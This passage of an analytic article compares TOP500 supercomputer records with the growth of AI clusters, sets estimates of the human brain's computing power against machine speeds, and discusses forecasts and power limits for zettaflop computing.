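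Eagle's HPL score is equivalent to 39 teraflop/s per H100. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would score 3.9 exaflop/s, nearly twice as much as LineShine, and about 56,000 chips would match LineShine. Assuming the same rate for a larger cluster is somewhat generous, because the network of a cluster seven times as large as Eagle might not keep up with HPL's constant exchange of data. But a larger cluster also has memory for a larger matrix, which means more arithmetic for each number sent.

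The conversion does not carry over to newer chips. TOP500 lists a machine at the South Korean company NHN Cloud that uses Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, and has 643,072 cores and a speed of 137.4 petaflop/s. With 148 computing units per B200 and 72 processor cores per server, the core count implies 4,096 GPUs, or 33.5 teraflop/s each. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but 14 percent slower on HPL. Its 16-bit peak is about 67 times its HPL speed, so dividing by Eagle's 25 would overestimate the HPL score of a B200 cluster by a factor of about 2.7.

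Nvidia's next chip, the B300, has almost no 64-bit hardware left, and its 64-bit peak is about 1.3 teraflop/s. A cluster of 100,000 B300s would have a 16-bit peak of more than 200 exaflop/s, but its 64-bit peak would be 0.13 exaflop/s, less than a quarter of Eagle's HPL score.

### The growth of AI clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), associated with the research group Epoch AI, is the main study of how fast these clusters have grown. It covers about 500 systems and defines the speed of each as the total advertised peak speed of its AI chips. The speed of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes seven and a half years, about half as long as the step from petaflop to exaflop on the TOP500.

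In 2019 Summit was both the leading AI supercomputer and first on the TOP500, with a 16-bit peak of about 3.5 exaflop/s. By March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, with a peak of 200 exaflop/s, 57 times Summit's. Over almost the same period, from Summit to El Capitan, the TOP500 record rose twelvefold. Each comparison uses the same precision for both machines, so precision cannot explain the difference.

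The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so they contributed about equally to the growth of AI clusters. The TOP500 grew in a similar way before 2008, when buyers were also adding processors quickly. The cost and power needs of the leading AI clusters both doubled every year. Colossus had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power, seven times as much as LineShine.

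The estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth is less certain than a TOP500 growth rate because companies do not have to disclose their clusters. The study estimates that its data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The largest clusters are harder to hide, so the trend at the top should be more reliable than that percentage suggests. The choice of starting year also matters. Several systems from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the later trend, and it is unclear whether they were the largest until 2021 or whether the study missed others. If the early systems belong in the trend, growth was slower than 2.5 times a year.

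If the trend continued from Colossus, the leading cluster in December 2026 would have a 16-bit peak of about 1,000 exaflop/s. It would need roughly 450,000 B200s and, if power needs kept doubling every year, about one gigawatt. These figures extrapolate over 21 months, and a single large cluster finished early or late could make them wrong by a factor of two.

### Whether the list still shows the largest computers

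The TOP500 no longer includes the world's largest computers. Colossus needed about ten times as much power as El Capitan, a comparison that avoids the mismatch between 64-bit scores and 16-bit peaks. Colossus would also have ranked first on the TOP500. At Eagle's rate per chip, 200,000 H100s would score nearly 8 exaflop/s on HPL, more than four times El Capitan's score.

AI companies have little reason to submit their machines to the TOP500 list. A full-scale benchmark run occupies the whole machine for hours, after a good deal of tuning, and competitors can learn from the result how much hardware a company has. The benchmark also measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI companies' customers do not care about.

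Defenders of the list usually say that it ranks machines for scientific simulation. Lockwood, who works for the data storage company VAST Data, accepts that giant AI systems are missing but thinks that LineShine's entry restored the list's credibility as a ranking of simulation machines. This seems right, though it is a narrower claim than people usually take from a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The list also has an advantage over any survey of AI clusters because its scores are measured. Figures for AI clusters come from multiplying a chip count, often an estimate, by the performance per chip given on a data sheet. They do not show that all the chips worked together on one problem, or even that all of them were installed and running.

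If Colossus had entered the list in 2025 with 8 exaflop/s, the record would have about doubled each year since Frontier, growing faster than it did between ASCI Red and Roadrunner. The slow growth of the official record since 2022 therefore mostly reflects what governments and research centres bought, and is a poor measure of the largest machine that the industry could build. Even with AI clusters on the list, HPL scores would soon have stopped reflecting their size, because a company using chips like the B300 can build a much larger cluster than Colossus and get a far lower score.

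## Forecasts of brain-scale and zettaflop computing

Forecasters were comparing supercomputers with the human brain well before the first petaflop/s machine. They usually estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does, then extend the growth curve of computer speed until it reaches that number. Predictions of computer speed have mostly been right to within a few years. Estimates for the brain differ by many orders of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology a computer has to copy.

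### Four estimates

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

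The scaling step is the weak one. Moravec had earlier scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a poor guide to the rest of the brain because it is flat and highly specialised. He roughly estimated that 10^16 signals pass between groups of neurons in the cortex each second. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, since one large neuron uses as much of the body's resources as two small ones and may do as much. He accepted that the retina could be more or less efficient than other brain tissue.

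The inventor Ray Kurzweil combined several extrapolations of this kind in 2005. Moravec's retina figures and a model of how people locate sounds both gave about 10^14 operations per second, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10^15. Kurzweil added a margin and used 10^16. Copying a particular person's mind might mean modelling individual connections between neurons, so he allowed 10^19 for that.

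Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did not settle on a single number. In a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, they worked out the cost of simulating a human brain at different levels of detail. They multiplied the number of parts by the operations per part and the time steps per second:

- A model that lumps neurons into populations has 10^13 connections, with one operation each and 100 steps a second, and needs 10^15 operations per second.
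- A spiking network, in which every neuron fires its own pulses, needs 10^18 according to their table. The factors they give (10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps) actually multiply to 10^19.
- A model of the electrical state of every short stretch of every neuron needs 10^22.
- A model of individual molecules needs 10^43.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the answer. He gave most weight to counting the signals received by synapses (the junctions between neurons). The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, matching the brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

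His second method, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate. The third derives an upper bound from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit at body temperature physically requires at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The fourth, which he only sketched, uses the amount of communication within the brain.

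Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are required at under 10 percent. He also listed reasons his main range could be too low. If a computer has to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a signal arrives, it needs at least 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. One detailed model of a single neuron takes 10^10 operations per second, which scales to 10^21 for the whole brain. He also suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures.

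### The estimates against the record

| Speed (operations/s) | First No. 1 system above it | List | Brain estimate at this speed | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | BlueGene/L | June 2005 | Moravec | about 2008 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner | June 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom, neuron populations | 2008 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner | June 2008 | Carlsmith, probably enough | none |
| 10^16 | K computer | November 2011 | Kurzweil | 2010 |
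| 10^17 | Summit | June 2018 | Carlsmith, top of main range | none |
| 10^18 | Frontier | June 2022 | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 2019 |
| 10^22 | none yet | – | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 2033 |

These did well as forecasts of supercomputer speed. Moravec expected the leading machines "a decade hence" to be more than powerful enough, and was about three years too cautious. Kurzweil told Computerwoche that two planned Japanese supercomputers would reach 10^16 by 2010, and the Japanese K computer did so a year late. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed tenfold growth every 3.7 years, the pace of the list from 1993 to 2008, so the later slowdown accounts for their error. Their table gives these dates for a $1 million computer, but the series starts with Roadrunner, which cost over $100 million, so the dates are forecasts for the fastest supercomputer of the time.

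Sandberg and Bostrom thought they didn't need an exact estimate of the brain's computing requirements, because a tenfold error would move the date by only about five years. That was reasonable at the time, but at the pace since Frontier, the same error moves the date by 13 years. They expected supercomputers to reach 10^22 FLOPS in 2033. That would now happen around 2043 at the petaflop-to-exaflop pace, or around 2075 at the pace since Frontier. They also expected full human brain emulation before mid-century if electrical detail is enough, which now looks possible but far from certain.

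### What a crossing shows

The figures in the table are not directly comparable, because Moravec counted general computer instructions, Carlsmith counted floating-point operations without specifying their precision, and the TOP500 counts 64-bit arithmetic. None of the brain estimates needs 64 bits, and Sandberg and Bostrom's electrical model stores each variable in a single byte. Computers crossed the thresholds earlier in low-precision arithmetic. A genomics program on Summit passed 10^18 operations per second in 2018, four years before Frontier did so in 64-bit arithmetic, and the AI cluster Colossus had a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10^20 in 2025.

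Accounting for memory makes the dates later. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would always keep up with the arithmetic, but warned that they often do not. Simulating a synapse takes few operations per number fetched from memory, so a brain simulation probably resembles the memory-bound HPCG benchmark more than HPL. On HPCG, no listed machine passed Kurzweil's 10^16 until Fugaku did in 2020, and even LineShine has not come near 10^17.

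Even a machine with enough speed and memory needs the right software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith notes that nobody had yet built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions, although simulating its nervous system would take little of a modern computer's power. If the software has to learn its task, training it takes much more computation than running it once. One image classifier he cites uses about 10^10 operations per picture but took about 10^19 to train.

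A common reply is that the estimates date when hardware stops being the limit, and that software follows later. Moravec roughly agreed. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use a supercomputer to imitate one person, and cared more about when the same power would be cheap, which he expected in the 2020s. His *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date when machines start to rival human intelligence, at the same 10^14 instructions per second.

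In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI for about 2010. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that the real Moravec had forecast cheap hardware as a prerequisite, without committing to how long the research would then take. This is fair to Moravec, but the forecast is then little help in predicting when the software will arrive.

The usefulness of a hardware forecast depends on whether hardware was holding AI research back. Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". Hanson pointed out that Moravec's evidence came from chess, vision and speech, which many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Progress in other fields might be limited by a lack of knowledge instead.

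Later chess data support both of them. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, reported under Yudkowsky's essay that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But better software matters much more at the playing strength of 2015, because no practical amount of hardware would bring the old programs to that level.

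### Brain simulations on supercomputers

Actual simulations give a rough check on the estimates.

| Year | Computer | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | cluster of 27 processors | 100 billion | 10^15 | 50 days |
| 2006 | IBM Blue Gene | 22 million | 11 billion | 99 minutes |
| 2007 | IBM Blue Gene/L | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 seconds |
| 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |
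| 2025 | Fugaku | about 9 million | 26 billion | about half a minute |

Eugene Izhikevich's 2005 simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, and it ran on a computer smaller than those many university departments owned. The computer did not have enough memory to store the connections between neurons, so the program generated random ones again each time it needed them. The number of neurons in a simulation is therefore a poor measure of how closely it resembles a brain.

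The two Blue Gene runs used hardware with about the same peak speed, 11.5 teraflop/s, but modelled neurons in very different detail. The 2006 run gave each neuron six compartments with realistic electrical behaviour. Running that model in real time would have taken about 6 million operations per second per synapse, or 6 × 10^21 for a brain with 10^15 synapses. The 2007 run used simple spiking neurons, and the same calculation gives 2 × 10^18 for the whole brain. Both results are close to Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for those levels of detail, but the agreement is only rough because the calculation assumes the hardware ran at its peak speed.

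The K computer also simulated simple neurons, but scaling its run up to a whole brain gives nearly 3 × 10^21, about a thousand times the 2007 figure. Its processors probably spent their time delivering signals to scattered places in memory. The Fugaku run modelled a mouse cortex, with neurons in much greater biological detail. At the same efficiency, simulating 10^15 synapses in real time would take about a million Fugakus. Better programs could greatly reduce that number, but the record-holding machines are still very far from simulating a human brain with detailed models.

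### When a zettaflop/s might come

A zettaflop/s is 10^21 operations per second, 455 times LineShine's HPL score of June 2026. The forecast date for reaching it depends almost entirely on which period of past growth one extrapolates.

| Pace continued from LineShine | Growth factor per year | One zettaflop/s on HPL |
|---|---|---|
| Teraflop to petaflop | 1.87 | 2036 |
| Petaflop to exaflop | 1.64 | 2038 |
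| Roadrunner to LineShine | 1.53 | 2040 |
| Since Frontier | 1.19 | 2061 |

The third row is probably the best simple extrapolation, because it covers the whole period since the slowdown and does not end at Frontier's unusually large jump. It still assumes that record holders will keep growing in cost and power as they did after 2008.

In 2018 Chinese researchers forecast a zettaflop machine for about 2035. Starting from Summit's score that June, the record would have had to grow by a factor of 1.70 a year, somewhat less than in the best years of the TOP500 list. It has since grown by a factor of only 1.44 a year, so reaching a zettaflop/s by the end of 2035 would now require a factor of 1.9 a year, which is faster than any recent trend on the list.

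Power is the harder part of the forecast. TOP500 gives El Capitan's efficiency as 60.94 gigaflop/s per watt. At that rate a zettaflop machine would draw

10^21 / (60.94 × 10^9) ≈ 16.4 × 10^9 watts,

or 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. KAIROS, a small French system that leads the efficiency ranking at 73.28 gigaflop/s per watt, brings this down only to about 14 gigawatts.

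China's National University of Defense Technology proposed limiting a zettaflop machine to 100 megawatts. This allows 0.1 picojoules per operation, compared with El Capitan's 16. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, as it did between Roadrunner and Frontier, it would reach that target around 2040, which fits the extrapolation quite well. But El Capitan is only 17 percent more efficient than Frontier was in 2022. At that rate, a zettaflop machine would still need about 9 gigawatts in 2038.

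Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study's forecast that heat would become the main obstacle between an exaflop/s and a zettaflop/s. One proposed solution is reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits and so saves the energy that erasure requires. At the time of their roadmap, the best working versions still used about a hundred times the theoretical minimum energy.

### The argument that speed had already peaked

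Végh (2019), in *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing*, argued that supercomputers had practically reached their limit. He started from Amdahl's law, which concerns work that only partly divides among processors. If a share α of the work can run in parallel on k processors, the machine reaches a fraction

E = 1 / (k(1 − α) + α)

of its theoretical maximum. However many processors the owner adds, the machine never runs more than 1/(1 − α) times as fast as one of them. Végh counted all waiting and communication as work that cannot run in parallel. Signals take time to cross a machine, so he thought that this share could not fall much further.

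The record at the time was 149 petaflop/s, and LineShine is 15 times as fast. Applying Végh's formula to earlier machines suggests why the argument failed. ASCI Red reached 74 percent of its maximum with 7,264 processors, so the share of work it could not divide among them was about 5 × 10^-5. If that share had stayed fixed, adding more of the same processors could not have taken it past 4 teraflop/s. LineShine's share is about 1.8 × 10^-8, and its cores are about a thousand times as fast as ASCI Red's processors. The same calculation puts its ceiling at 11 exaflop/s, but there is little reason to trust this ceiling more than the earlier one.

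The share keeps falling partly because HPL lets the problem grow with the machine, and a larger matrix spreads the fixed delays over much more useful work. Végh's argument applies more strongly to brain simulation, for which he also derived a limit. A human brain has a fixed size, so a computer simulating it in real time cannot spread the delays over a larger problem.

### Zettaflop claims in low precision

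Companies already sell zettaflop systems, as measured in low-precision arithmetic. In 2024 Oracle advertised a cluster of up to 131,072 Nvidia B200s with a peak of 2.4 zettaflop/s. That is about 18 petaflop/s per chip, Nvidia's figure for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, which includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without the skipped operations the peak is 1.2 zettaflop/s, and in 16-bit arithmetic it is about 0.3 zettaflop/s. If each chip ran HPL as fast as those in NHN Cloud's B200 machine, the full cluster would score 4.4 exaflop/s, which is twice LineShine's score and about 1/550 of the advertised peak.

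FugakuNEXT, which RIKEN plans as Fugaku's successor for around 2030, is also called a zettascale machine. The target announced in 2025 was a peak of about 600 exaflop/s in 8-bit arithmetic, again with sparsity. Both figures are theoretical maxima. The highest measured HPL-MxP score, El Capitan's, is a sixtieth of a zettaflop/s.
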